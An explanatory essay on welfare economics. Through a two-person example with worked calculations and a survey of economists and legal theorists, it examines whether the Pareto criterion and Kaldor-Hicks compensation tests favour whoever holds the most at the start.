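# Do the Pareto Criterion and Compensation Tests Favour Whoever Starts Ahead?

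## Pareto improvements, compensation tests and starting points

The Pareto criterion and the compensation test are two standards that economists use to judge whether a change, such as a new law or a construction project, is an improvement. A change meets the Pareto criterion, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), if at least one person gains and nobody loses. It passes the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Both standards belong to welfare economics, the branch that evaluates policies. Cost-benefit analysis is an attempt to put the compensation test into practice.

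The Pareto criterion and compensation tests both measure gains and losses from the status quo, in which some people usually hold far more than others. Critics say that the tests therefore protect wealth and power, regardless of how people acquired them. Defenders reply that agreement has to start from people's current positions, or that redistribution is a separate task. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because people use Pareto's name for two quite different claims, and partly because "protecting the rich" can mean several things.

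### Ann, Ben and the Pareto test

Suppose a society has only two people and one good. Ann has 90 units and Ben has 10, written (90, 10). This is the starting distribution, meaning who holds which goods, income or rights before the change being judged. Economists also call these holdings initial endowments. Both tests give the same result whether Ann earned, inherited or stole her 90 units.

To decide who gains and who loses from a proposed change, one compares its outcome with a baseline. The baseline is usually the starting distribution, but it need not be. Suppose Ann's holdings were about to shrink from 90 to 75 whatever anyone did. A change that leaves her with 80 makes her 10 units worse off than she is today, but 5 units better off than she would otherwise have been. From here on, the baseline is (90, 10).

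A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off than the baseline and nobody worse off. Growth that takes the pair to (95, 12) qualifies because both have more than before, even though Ann gets five of the seven new units and the gap between them widens from 80 to 83. Growth to (97, 10), where Ann gets every new unit, also qualifies. The example assumes that each of them cares only about their own holdings. If Ben minded Ann getting richer, he might count himself worse off. A pure transfer to (60, 40) does not qualify, because Ann loses 30.

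A state is Pareto optimal when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. If two people divide a fixed total of 100 units between them, every division is Pareto optimal, including (50, 50) and (100, 0), because one person can gain a unit only if the other loses it. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, recalls hearing the economist Amartya Sen say in a seminar, "A society can be Pareto Optimal and still be perfectly disgusting."

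With more than one good, some ways of dividing the goods are not optimal. Suppose Ann would give up to three loaves for a bottle of wine, and Ben would give a bottle for one loaf. If Ann gives Ben two loaves for a bottle, both are better off, so their original holdings were not optimal. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, gave the general condition that the rate at which a person would just be willing to trade one good for another must be the same for everyone who consumes both. Very unequal holdings can meet that condition as easily as equal ones. Hicks noted that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth.

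### Why economists stopped adding up welfare

Pareto favoured free trade and wanted to show, by economic theory alone, that free competition serves a society best. He did not set out to defend the rich. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, traces the concept to an 1894 article, and by then Pareto had already complained in print that the state favoured the affluent classes, an arrangement he called bourgeois socialism.

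Pareto's first proof added together different people's satisfactions. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that these cannot be summed, so he reworked it. In the new version, a change in methods of production that benefits everyone certainly raises the welfare of the group. If it benefits some people and harms others, their gains and losses are in units that nobody can compare. Pareto stressed that liberals and socialists could both accept the theorem, because it concerned the production of goods and not their distribution. He eventually concluded that pure economics cannot show a liberal economy to be better than a socialist one, a result that Mornati thinks he may not have expected.

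English economists continued to add up different people's utilities. Their best-known argument, most closely associated with Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), starts from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that the more of something a person has, the less an extra unit is worth to them. Moving a unit from Ann, who has 90, to Ben, who has 10, should then harm her little and help him a good deal. So the transfer to (60, 40) ought to raise total welfare, as long as it does not reduce production.

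Robbins (1932) thought that this argument relied on an unstated assumption. Diminishing marginal utility describes how one person values successive units. It does not imply that a unit matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, because that compares the experiences of two people. If observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A or watch what A chooses. Neither method can settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each insist on being the more satisfied, a blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither can look into the other's mind.

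Robbins gave the example of a member of a high caste who claims that his own people get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as people of lower castes. He accepted that one might call this claim hateful, but held that no observation could refute it. The democratic assumption that people in similar circumstances have equal capacities for satisfaction has no more scientific basis, and rests on convenience or morals.

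Robbins accepted a place for comparisons of welfare in economics, though many later writers thought he had banned them altogether. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, quotes at length his 1938 reply to critics, in which he described his politics as a provisional utilitarianism and agreed that economists should go on assuming equal capacities and working out what follows. He asked only that they admit where the assumption comes from, since "its justification is more ethical than scientific". On this view, one may still favour the transfer to (60, 40) but may not claim that economic science has proved it to be an improvement.

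Even in this milder form, the argument left economists with little they could recommend professionally. Without comparisons between people, they could endorse only Pareto improvements, and, as Kanbur observes, almost every real policy leaves someone worse off. Hicks feared that economists who only explained would avoid the live issues, and that this would bring on "the euthanasia of our science".

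### The compensation test of 1939

Hicks compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could throw them away and use his own, judging society by his personal idea of the good, as prophets and social reformers did. Or he could average the readings, as Pigou did. But an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another. Hicks considered counting everyone equally "just one possible system of weights like the rest".

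Kaldor had found a way round the difficulty a few months earlier. His example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain prices high in Britain. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his argument that an economist need not weigh the landlords' loss of welfare against everyone else's gain. It is enough to show that the rest of the community could fully compensate the landlords and still be better off. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate them was a political question, on which an economist could hardly give a professional opinion.

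Hicks reached the same test by a different argument. Almost any economic reform alters prices, and a price change helps people on one side of a market and hurts people on the other. Strictly, then, no simple reform is a Pareto improvement. But one can always imagine the government taxing the winners to compensate the losers. So Hicks also accepted any change that would still produce a net gain if the losers were compensated.

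The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law* gives a formal version of the test, in which state X passes against state Y if some redistribution of what people hold in X would be a Pareto improvement on Y. Two further changes to Ann and Ben's holdings show how this works.

A change passes the compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Ann and Ben start at (90, 10). A reform that takes them to (80, 50) costs Ann 10 units and gains Ben 40. It passes because Ben could give Ann 12 units, leaving them at (92, 38), where both are better off than at the start. A project that takes them to (110, 5) gains Ann 20 and costs Ben 5. It also passes, because Ann could give Ben 8, leaving them at (102, 13). The transfer to (60, 40) fails because Ben gains exactly the 30 units Ann loses, so compensating her would return him to 10.

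| Change | Ann | Ben | Total | Pareto improvement? | Passes the compensation test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 90 | 10 | 100 | | |
| Growth | 95 | 12 | 107 | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | 60 | 40 | 100 | No | No |
| Reform | 80 | 50 | 130 | No | Yes |
| Project | 110 | 5 | 115 | No | Yes |

With a single good, a change passes the compensation test if it increases the total. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law confirms that adding gains and losses in this way involves no contradiction, although with several goods the test can approve both a change and its reversal.

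The reform and the project both pass the compensation test and fail the Pareto test. Ann loses a ninth of what she has under the reform, and Ben loses half of what he has under the project, but the compensation test treats them alike. In this example, at least, the compensation test protects Ann less than the Pareto test does, since it allows a reform that she would want to stop.

It matters a good deal whether the winners pay. If Ann goes ahead with the project and gives Ben 8 units, the project and the payment together are a Pareto improvement, and, as Kanbur points out, the compensation test then adds nothing. If she gives him nothing, he is left with 5. Kanbur can justify calling that an improvement only by adding up gains and losses unit for unit, no matter whose they are. But counting everyone's units equally is itself a value judgment about distribution, which nothing in the test justifies,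 and Hicks's complaint about Pigou's weights seems to apply to it too.

Hicks was uneasy about leaving losers uncompensated. He wrote that in practice "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", enough to give sound policy a bad name. Still, he did not say that the winners should always pay. That was a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict, and he thought no generally acceptable principle could settle it. In practice, he advised considering every reform together with some scheme of compensation and judging the whole package. Because the taxes that pay for compensation also affect production, some reforms with small gains would not be worth having.

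### The Pareto principle and the Pareto requirement

The Pareto principle is the claim that a Pareto improvement is always a change for the better. It is easy to confuse with the Pareto requirement, the much stronger claim that only Pareto improvements may be made.

The principle supports the growth to (95, 12). It implies nothing for or against the transfer, the reform or the project, because each has a loser. For instance, it ranks neither (60, 40) nor (90, 10) above the other. Someone who wants the transfer can therefore accept the principle in full and use a further standard, such as a special concern for the worse off, to settle the cases it leaves open.

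The requirement forbids the transfer, the reform and the project, so it protects Ben's 10 units as well as Ann's 90. Unlike the principle, it also favours whichever state already exists. If Ann and Ben had started at (60, 40), the principle would still leave that state and (90, 10) unranked, but the requirement would forbid the move to (90, 10) instead of the move away from it.

Kanbur's experience shows how easily the principle can turn into the requirement. As a young economist, he was outraged that economists could not declare it an improvement to take a dollar from a billionaire and give it to a pauper. Strictly, the rule that angered him did not count against the transfer. But his anger had some basis, because if economists may recommend only what they can declare an improvement, and governments act on their recommendations, the principle has much the same effect as the requirement.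 Others have openly argued for something close to the requirement, including the economist James Buchanan and, more recently, some people who propose limits on what a powerful AI may do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1989 proof that the Pareto principle can conflict with consistent collective choice under uncertainty when people disagree both about which of two outcomes is better and about how likely some event is. This is a real problem for the principle, but it does not depend on who owns what, so it does not support the charge that the principle favours the rich.

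### Four ways to favour the starting distribution

That charge can mean at least four things, and one of them may be true of a test when the others are false.

- The test gives holders a veto. Under the Pareto requirement, Ann can block the transfer or the reform simply because she would lose by it.
- The test limits which outcomes a society can reach. Hicks remarked in a footnote that many optima are out of reach from a given start, because getting there would leave someone worse off; (80, 50) is out of reach from (90, 10), for example, but not from (50, 50).
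- The test counts money from people who already have more. Analysts often measure a gain by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain something, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this depends partly on what the person is able to pay: Ben cannot offer more than 10 for anything, however badly he wants it.
- The test sets the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. If Ann keeps 90 and Ben keeps 10 whenever they cannot agree, Ben has far more reason than Ann to fear a breakdown.

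## How a rule of Pareto improvements protects whoever starts ahead

The Pareto requirement, which allows only Pareto improvements, guarantees Ann and Ben at least what they hold at the start. Critics point out that this guarantees Ann 90 units and Ben only 10. Because Ann cannot fall below 90, Ben can catch up only through growth that gives him at least 80 more units.

### How far growth can change the shares

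Suppose Ann starts with *a* units out of a total of *S*, which leaves Ben with *S* − *a*. The total then grows to *T*, and they divide all of it between them. Under the rule, neither can end with less than they started with. Ann must therefore get at least *a*, and because Ben must get at least *S* − *a*, she can get at most *T* − (*S* − *a*), or *a* + *T* − *S*. Her minimum and maximum differ by *T* − *S*, the amount of growth, so only the new units are open to division.

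| Start | New total | Ann ends with | Ben ends with | Are equal shares possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 10) | 120 | 90 to 110 | 10 to 30 | No |
| (50, 50) | 120 | 50 to 70 | 50 to 70 | Yes |
| (90, 10) | 180 | 90 to 170 | 10 to 90 | Yes, if Ben gets every new unit |
| (50, 50) | 180 | 50 to 130 | 50 to 130 | Yes |

When the total grows to 120, the two starts have no outcome in common. Ann gets at least 90 from (90, 10) but at most 70 from (50, 50). The two starts first share an outcome when the total reaches 140, and that outcome is (90, 50).

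Equal division becomes a Pareto improvement on (90, 10) only when half the total is at least 90, so the total must reach 180. At 2% growth a year, that would take about 30 years, and Ann would have to receive none of the growth. If they shared the new units equally, the gap between them would stay at 80.

With more people, the threshold can be much higher. Equal shares are possible only once the average holding reaches what the richest person had at the start, so the total must grow by a factor equal to the richest person's initial holding divided by the initial average. For Ann, that is 90/50, or 1.8. In a country whose richest resident owned 10,000 times the average, total wealth would have to grow 10,000-fold, with none of the increase going to that resident. Enough growth would eventually make any division possible, but ordinary growth would fall far short of that amount.

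These figures are based on a single good that people can transfer without loss, and on growth that does not depend on how they share that good. If growth depends on Ann's cooperation, she can probably bargain for more than her minimum.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, described a similar limit for a fixed stock of several goods divided between two people. He plotted one person's position against the other's and drew a curve through all the efficient divisions. If the two start at a wasteful division, inside the curve, only one short stretch of the curve leaves neither of them worse off. A much more equal division may lie elsewhere on the curve, but moving there would make one of them worse off, so it does not count as a Pareto improvement.

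### Why later steps never undo an unjust gain

A series of Pareto improvements, however long, can no more leave someone worse off than they were at the start than a single one can. Nobody loses in the first step, so everyone is at least as well off after it as at the start. Nobody loses in the second step either, so this is still true after it, and the same reasoning covers every further step.

Whom the Pareto requirement protects depends on when it takes effect. Suppose Ann and Ben each held 50 units until Ann stole 40 of Ben's, which left her with 90. The requirement would have forbidden the theft if it had already been in force, because Ben lost. If it takes effect the day after, it forbids taking the 40 units back, because Ann would lose. Growth can still bring Ben back to 50 once the total reaches 140, but Ann never has to give up what she stole.

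A series of steps can delay equal division longer than one large step. Suppose the total grows from 100 to 120 and Ann takes all of the increase, giving (110, 10). This becomes the baseline for the next step, so Ann's minimum is now 110, and equal division has to wait until the total reaches 220 instead of 180. Because each step sets a new baseline, the order of proposals also matters. From (90, 10), both (97, 10) and (92, 15) are Pareto improvements with the same total. Adopting either one rules out the other, so whoever controls the order of proposals can settle the distribution without breaking the rule.

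In *Economics cannot isolate itself from political theory*, Markey-Towler (2017) proved that one person can grow richer without limit while everyone else's wealth stays the same, with every step being a Pareto improvement. The proof assumes that people care only about their own goods and always prefer more. Each step meets the criterion whether or not that person deserves the gain.

The steps that increase Ann's fortune are Pareto improvements only if Ben doesn't object to them, or if his objection doesn't count as a loss. Her lead can then grow for ever. If such objections do count, many other changes also fail the test, because someone will usually object to them. Markey-Towler argued that, outside extreme cases, every state of the world is then Pareto optimal, which would mean the rule allows almost no change.

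### Serfdom can be efficient

Sen made much the same complaint about states of affairs, rather than changes, when he remarked that a society can be Pareto optimal and still disgusting. Kanbur adds that Sen's objections went beyond the treatment of redistribution. Sen also held that people's wellbeing is not the only thing that matters in judging a state of affairs.

Rawls argued the complaint more fully. Everyone thinks it matters which of several people owns everything, although each of those divisions is efficient. Rawls thought it just as unreasonable to be indifferent between whole social systems. Serfdom may be impossible to reform significantly without making landowners worse off, in which case it is efficient. Under the same conditions, a system of free labour may be impossible to change without making free labourers worse off, so it is efficient too. Because the two systems cannot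 both be just, Rawls concluded that efficiency "cannot serve alone as a conception of justice".

Rawls then considered the reply that a competitive market with careers open to talent should determine which efficient outcome is reached. Under standard assumptions, such a market does reach an efficient outcome, but which one depends on the income, wealth and abilities that people bring to it. Anyone who calls the result just must therefore also defend how people came by those assets. Rawls doubted that anyone could, because present holdings are the accumulated effect of talent, upbringing, accident and luck, which he considered morally arbitrary.

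Rawls's argument defeats the claim that efficiency alone makes a distribution just. Someone who defends Ann's 90 units on other grounds, such as that she earned them, can accept everything Rawls says about efficiency and dispute only his view of luck and talent.

### Rae on unanimous consent

The natural way to apply the Pareto requirement in politics is to demand unanimous consent, which some political theorists have admired as an ideal. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argued that this ideal is logically unattainable. Ben does not consent to (90, 10) and Ann does not consent to (60, 40), but they have to live with some distribution. If they keep the present one because they cannot agree, Ben lives under an arrangement he rejects. Rae approvingly cited the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that government inaction is as much a choice of policy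 as action.

Any unanimity rule therefore needs a default for when people disagree, and anyone who likes the default can get it by refusing to agree to anything else. Theorists of consent have chosen different defaults. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell wanted public spending to need unanimous consent to continue as well as to increase. Under his rule, Ann could end a programme that feeds Ben by withdrawing her consent. If existing policy were the default, Ben could keep the programme going by refusing to agree to end it. On Rae's reading, the American politician John C. Calhoun, who opposed federal tariffs on behalf of South Carolina, wanted a veto over existing laws as well as new ones because his region was already losing under the existing ones.

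In Rae's example, such a veto entitles him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat even if your sick child goes unfed.

Some opponents of redistribution object to unanimity rules too. In a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard complained that the unanimity rule in James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) looked libertarian but was really a "fallacious support for the status quo", whatever that happened to be. The complaint makes sense from his side, because if a government has already taken someone's property and given it to a favourite, a rule that starts from current holdings protects the new owner.

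But the veto also protects people who have very little. Kanbur notes that most reforms set some poor people against others. He imagines one that gives one poor person 100 and takes 30 from another who is equally poor. For an additional 10, the government could redesign it so that each gains 30. Kanbur prefers the second version, although the total gain is 60 instead of 70, because he does not think one poor person's gain cancels another's loss. This has brought him partway back to the Pareto criterion that outraged him as a student, though he would still take from the rich to give to the poor. He wants Ben to have a veto but not Ann, and the Pareto requirement gives one to both.

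Abolishing the veto would not necessarily help Ben either. Rae conceded that other voting rules, like unanimity, can pass over changes that would benefit everyone and do not reliably produce equal outcomes.

### Calabresi's empty set

The discussion so far has assumed that there is growth to share out. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991) that no Pareto improvements are possible without some kind of innovation.

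Calabresi started from the economist Ronald Coase's observation that making deals involves transaction costs. People have to find out what a change would do, agree on how to split the gains, compensate anyone who would lose, and enforce the agreement. Economists often describe these costs as obstacles that keep a society below its Pareto frontier, the set of achievable states in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Calabresi argued that the costs help determine where the frontier is, just as friction in engines does. A society would be richer with frictionless engines or manna from heaven, but people don't call an economy inefficient for lacking them.

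If transaction costs are real constraints, a society is always at its Pareto frontier or about to reach it. If an available change harmed nobody, nobody would have had a reason to object, so people would already have made it. Anyone who objects to a change expects to lose something from it. Calabresi counted losses broadly, including distress at seeing undeserving people gain and the loss of a bargaining chip. He thought that anyone who dismisses such losses as unworthy has begun to weigh one person's interests against another's, which the Pareto criterion was supposed to avoid.

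The law could remove the obstacles by making bargaining easier or replacing it with something better. Calabresi argued that if nobody expected to lose from this, the obstacles would have gone long ago. If somebody does expect to lose, and the winners have no workable way to compensate them, then removing the obstacles is not a Pareto improvement either.

Combined with the Pareto requirement, this would keep Ann and Ben at (90, 10) until somebody discovered something new. Even then, most discoveries would fail the test because they leave some people worse off. The steam engine led to many accidents, and manna from heaven would ruin farmers. One could require innovators to compensate losers in advance, but Calabresi warned that this might create a "conservative bias" and block changes that would greatly help deserving people and do little harm to others.

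Calabresi thought the present might be far from the best that people could achieve, and he did not conclude that society should stay as it is. Since nearly every choice has losers, he wanted economists to say openly who loses and to argue about whether the gains justify the losses.

### Does Calabresi prove too much?

Taken literally, his argument implies that every society in history has been efficient, including the worst governed. He could accept that, because he did not use "efficient" to mean desirable. A more serious problem is that no evidence could count against his argument. When people are slow to adopt a change that would help everyone, he classes the delay as a transaction cost. His claim that no costless improvements remain is then true by definition, and we cannot infer from it how many improvements a competent government might find.

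Calabresi also counted as a loser anyone who expects to lose, "rightly or wrongly". Suppose Ben opposes the growth to (95, 12) because he mistakenly thinks it will leave him with 8 rather than 12. The growth is still a Pareto improvement, and his mistake can stop it only if he has a veto. Calabresi's argument is therefore much stronger against a rule of unanimous consent than against a test based on actual outcomes.

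Calabresi conceded part of this. Discoveries, forced changes and accidents, he allowed, can turn out to have left everyone better off, and it may be worth paying economists to persuade people that a change would benefit them all. He also suggested looking first for innovations that might let everyone gain. That makes the Pareto criterion useful again for sorting new proposals.

After chairing the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, Stiglitz gave a lecture, *The Private Uses of Public Interests* (1998), that asked why even Pareto improvements were so hard to carry out. He had seen a few possible changes that were strictly Pareto improvements and many more that would have hurt only a small group. In a later article, he recalled being puzzled that reforms the council believed to be Pareto improvements, "or near enough", could not get through.

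His experience supports Calabresi's claim that strict improvements are rare. It counts against the claim that people adopt them at once, unless one takes the resistance as proof that somebody stood to lose. But critics of the Pareto requirement only need strict improvements to be rare. If they are, a government bound by the requirement can do very little, and people who are doing well can expect to keep doing well.

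### How the principle turns into the requirement

Defenders of the Pareto principle can reply that none of this counts against it, since even someone who favours the transfer to (60, 40) can accept the principle. Rawls assumed that people choosing principles of justice would accept efficiency as one way to judge institutions.

I think the reply is right about the veto, about consent and about stolen goods, all of which trouble only the requirement.

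Markey-Towler's example is different because each step that widens the gap between one person and everyone else counts as a Pareto improvement. An egalitarian may deny that (97, 10) is better than (90, 10). A defender of the Pareto principle can answer that wealth brings power. Calabresi observed that people use money to influence officials, through bribes or campaign contributions. If Ann's seven new units help her get laws that harm Ben, he is worse off even though he still has his 10 units, so the change was not a Pareto improvement.

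People arguing about policy often switch from the principle to the requirement without saying so, partly because of the word "optimal". Calling (90, 10) Pareto optimal means only that any change would make somebody worse off, but it sounds as if nothing better were possible. Rawls preferred "efficiency" because "optimality" suggests a much broader idea.

A move from an inefficient state to an efficient one is not always a Pareto improvement, as *Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, warns. Suppose Ann and Ben could produce 120 units but waste 20 and hold 50 each. If Ann held 105 and Ben 15, nothing would be wasted, so that state is Pareto optimal and the current one is not. But Ben would lose 35 units in the move, so it is not a Pareto improvement. The same distinction matters for the theorem that competitive markets reach Pareto optimal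 outcomes under certain assumptions. Markey-Towler complains that economists use the theorem to present free markets as best for society. Deregulation can leave some people worse off even if the market it creates is efficient.

The principle also changes when it becomes advice to governments. *Equity and the Pareto Principle* (2023) describes a popular version in which policy makers who pursue the public good would choose policies that are Pareto improvements. An official who looks only for such policies will reject the transfer to (60, 40), and so treat the lack of a ranking between the two distributions as a reason to keep the current one.

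Hockett (2006), in *Minding the Gaps*, asks what kind of group would want advice that ignores how each member is treated. He says the Pareto criterion is "prescriptively sterile" until people face the question of distribution directly. Ann and Ben cannot avoid that question by staying at (90, 10), because that is a distribution too.

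## How compensation tests depend on who holds what

Under the compensation test, Ann loses the veto that the Pareto requirement gives her. With a single good, an analyst only has to check whether the total has grown. But most policies also affect things like clean air, safety or legal rights, so the analyst has to put a price on each person's gain or loss. Those prices depend on how much money people have and who already owns what.

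### Kaldor's test and Hicks's test

The test described so far is Kaldor's. Economists distinguish it from Hicks's test, which *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) traces to an article Hicks published in 1940. A change passes Hicks's test if the losers could not bribe the winners to give it up.

To apply either test, analysts need two prices for each person: their willingness to pay, and their willingness to accept, which is the least they would take to give something up or to bear a loss. Lozada (2021) explains how the prices enter the tests:

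- A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners would pay more to have it than the losers would accept to put up with it.
- A change passes Hicks's test if the winners would demand more to go without it than the losers would pay to prevent it.

The two tests agree on the reform that takes Ann and Ben from (90, 10) to (80, 50). Ann loses 10 units, so she would need at least 10 as compensation and would pay up to 10 to stop the reform. Ben gains 40, so he would pay up to 40 for the reform and would need at least 40 to give it up. The tests can disagree only when the amount someone would pay for a thing differs from the amount they would accept for it.

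### Why Ann outbids Ben

Suppose a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of their money, plus an amount *v* if they own a bicycle. The logarithm is a simple way to represent diminishing marginal utility, because doubling someone's money always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. Ann again has 90 units of money and Ben has 10.

Someone with money *w* and no bicycle will pay at most the price p that leaves them no better off for buying it:

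ln(w − p) + v = ln(w), which gives p = w(1 − e^−v).

Someone who already has the bicycle will sell it for no less than the amount a that makes up for losing it:

ln(w + a) = ln(w) + v, which gives a = w(e^v − 1).

Both prices are proportional to the person's money. If *v* is 0.1 for both Ann and Ben, each would pay about 9.5% of their money for the bicycle, which is 8.56 units for Ann and 0.95 for Ben. To sell it, Ann would want 9.47 units and Ben 1.05.

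Moving the bicycle from Ben to Ann passes Kaldor's test, because Ann would pay up to 8.56 for it and Ben would accept as little as 1.05. Moving it from Ann to Ben fails, because Ben would pay at most 0.95 and Ann would want at least 9.47. Hicks's test gives the same results, so both tests favour Ann having the bicycle, even though she and Ben would give up the same share of their money for it.

Because the winner does not have to pay, Ann could simply take the bicycle. Lozada points out that a theft passes the test whenever the thief is rich enough to have paid the victim's price, and that the same theft fails if the thief is too poor. He sets aside the effect on incentives, which is the usual economic reason for punishing theft. If rich people could take what they liked, others would spend more on locks and less on things worth stealing. This gives an economist a reason to want a law against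 theft, but it does not change the test's result for a single bicycle.

### A right that stays where it starts

Compensation tests depend on more than wealth. Suppose Ann owns a workshop next to Ben's house, and one of them has the right to decide whether it runs at night. The right is worth *v* = 0.5 to Ann and *v* = 2 to Ben, because the noise would disturb his sleep.

| | Money | *v* | Would pay to get the right | Would accept to give it up |
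|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 0.5 | 35.4 | 58.4 |
| Ben | 10 | 2 | 8.65 | 63.9 |

If Ann holds the right, Ben can offer at most 8.65 for it, and she would accept no less than 58.4. If Ben holds it, Ann can offer at most 35.4, and he would accept no less than 63.9. Neither transfer passes Kaldor's test, so a rule that permits only changes that pass leaves the right with whoever had it first. Ben can't offer more than the 10 units he has, though he can ask for any amount when he is the holder.

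Hicks's test gives the opposite result. If Ann holds the right, she would pay 35.4 to prevent a transfer, but Ben would demand 63.9 to forgo it. She cannot bribe him, so the transfer passes. If Ben holds the right, he would pay 8.65 to prevent a transfer, but Ann would demand 58.4, so it passes too. Under Hicks's test, the right goes to whoever asks for it. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, argue that every economic definition of efficiency favours the wealthy, partly because some definitions give a large advantage to people who have political influence or can afford to sue quickly. Hicks's test gives them that advantage when it approves a transfer in either direction.

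The deadlock under Kaldor's test comes from the distribution of money. If Ann and Ben had 50 units each and Ann held the right, Ben would pay 43.2 for it and she would accept 32.4, so he could buy it. If Ben held it, she would offer only 19.7 and he would want 319. The test would therefore favour Ben having the right, whoever held it first. When they have 100 units between them, the deadlock occurs only if Ben has between about 5.8 and 42.9. With less, he would sell the right to Ann if he held it, and with more, he could buy it from her if she did.

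An analyst could avoid the deadlock by using the same kind of price for both people. In practice many use willingness to pay for losses as well as gains, because it is easier to measure. That would give the right to Ann, who would pay 35.4, while Ben would pay 8.65. Using willingness to accept for both would give it to Ben, who would require 63.9, while Ann would require 58.4. Neither method depends on who holds the right at the start, but they reach opposite conclusions, and the compensation principle gives no reason to prefer either.

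### The effect of ownership itself

In this model, the ratio of what someone would accept to what they would pay is e^v, whatever their wealth. The ratio is about 7.4 for Ben's sleep and almost exactly 1 for anything cheap. For example, someone with $50,000 who would pay $5 for a mug should be willing to sell it for about a twentieth of a cent more.

Measured gaps are much larger. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that on average people wanted about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) put the ratio at about 3.3, using a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of extreme results. In both reviews the ratio was smaller for ordinary goods than for things people do not usually buy, such as environmental quality. Wealth alone could produce a ratio of seven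 only if people were willing to give up 86% of their money for the thing in question, and hardly anything in these studies was worth that much.

Part of the gap may come from a lack of substitutes. In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann showed that standard theory allows a large gap when money cannot buy anything similar to what was lost. A person can replace a mug, but not a view or a quiet night. This would explain why the ratios are higher for environmental goods.

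It does not explain why people also ask more for mugs than they would pay. Many economists think that owning something makes people value it more, which they call the endowment effect. For example, a wine drinker may refuse to sell a bottle at the auction price but also refuse to buy another at that price. The economist Jack Knetsch, in a passage reproduced in *legal theory*, a Harvard web page on law and economics, reports that the gap between selling and buying prices persists when people trade real goods for real cash, and that wealth effects and limited incomes do not account for it. But Curran (1997), in *The Endowment Effect*, thought the effect posed less of a challenge to standard theory than it had once seemed to.

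If the endowment effect is real, who starts with a right matters even between people who are equally rich. Suppose Ann and Ben have 50 units each, and Ann holds a right worth *v* = 0.1 to her and 0.2 to him. By the formula, Ben would pay up to 9.06 for it and Ann would accept at least 5.26, so moving it to him passes Kaldor's test. If owning the right doubles her minimum price to 10.5, the same move fails.

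This protects poor owners as well as rich ones. Ben's attachment to his house raises the compensation a road builder must be able to pay for it, just as Ann's attachment does for hers. But people who own more have more things the higher price applies to, and people who own nothing don't benefit from it.

### What judges would do with the test

These problems matter most in law, where scholars have proposed using the test to decide who should have a right in the first place. The law and economics movement, led by the American judge Richard Posner, held that judges should choose the rules of property, contract and injury that pass the compensation test, and leave redistribution to legislatures and taxes. Duncan Kennedy, a leading figure in the left-wing critical legal studies movement, summed up that movement's objections in *law-and-economics from the perspective of critical legal studies*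 (1998), an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

Kennedy imagined cement plants that pollute nearby homes. The law lets any resident get a court order to stop the pollution. The residents would pay 10 to be rid of it, and the plants would want 20 to stop. If the plants could easily bargain with every resident, they would buy permission to pollute. They can't, so the court order would shut them down. A judge applying the test would therefore abolish the residents' right and let the plants pollute without paying. The residents would be much poorer, but the judge would regard that as a matter for the legislature.

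The judge in this example used the wrong price. The residents already hold the right, so Kaldor's test depends on what they would accept to give it up, which might be 30 even if they could pay only 10. The plants would pay at most 20, so the court order should stay. If the plants had held the right from the start, the residents' 10 would not have been enough to buy it, and the pollution should have continued. Kennedy also argued that whether pollution is efficient can depend on who starts with the right.

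He also noticed that the test often does not show which of two rules is better. Suppose the plants will keep running whether or not they have to pay damages. A rule that makes them pay and a rule that lets them pollute for free are then equally efficient, but only the first compensates the residents. A judge choosing between them therefore has to make the decision about distribution that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

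Kennedy's most original objection is that the test's results can depend on the order in which courts take up cases. Each ruling makes some people richer and others poorer, which changes what they can bid in the next case. Suppose a court first settles another dispute by moving 35 units of money from Ann to Ben, leaving them with 55 and 45. Ben would then pay 38.9 for the right to a quiet night, and Ann would accept 35.7, so the court should give it to him. If the court had taken up the workshop first, when they had 90 and 10, Ann would have kept the right. The court could correct this later, but courts rarely overrule themselves. Deciding rules one at a time can therefore produce very different legal codes depending on the order, even though every rule passed the test when the court adopted it.

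Setting all the rules at once does not help either, because every possible assignment of rights leads to its own efficient outcome. Kennedy cited 1975 and 1980 articles by the legal scholar Edwin Baker to support the view that the choice between assignments has to rest on rights, morality or politics.

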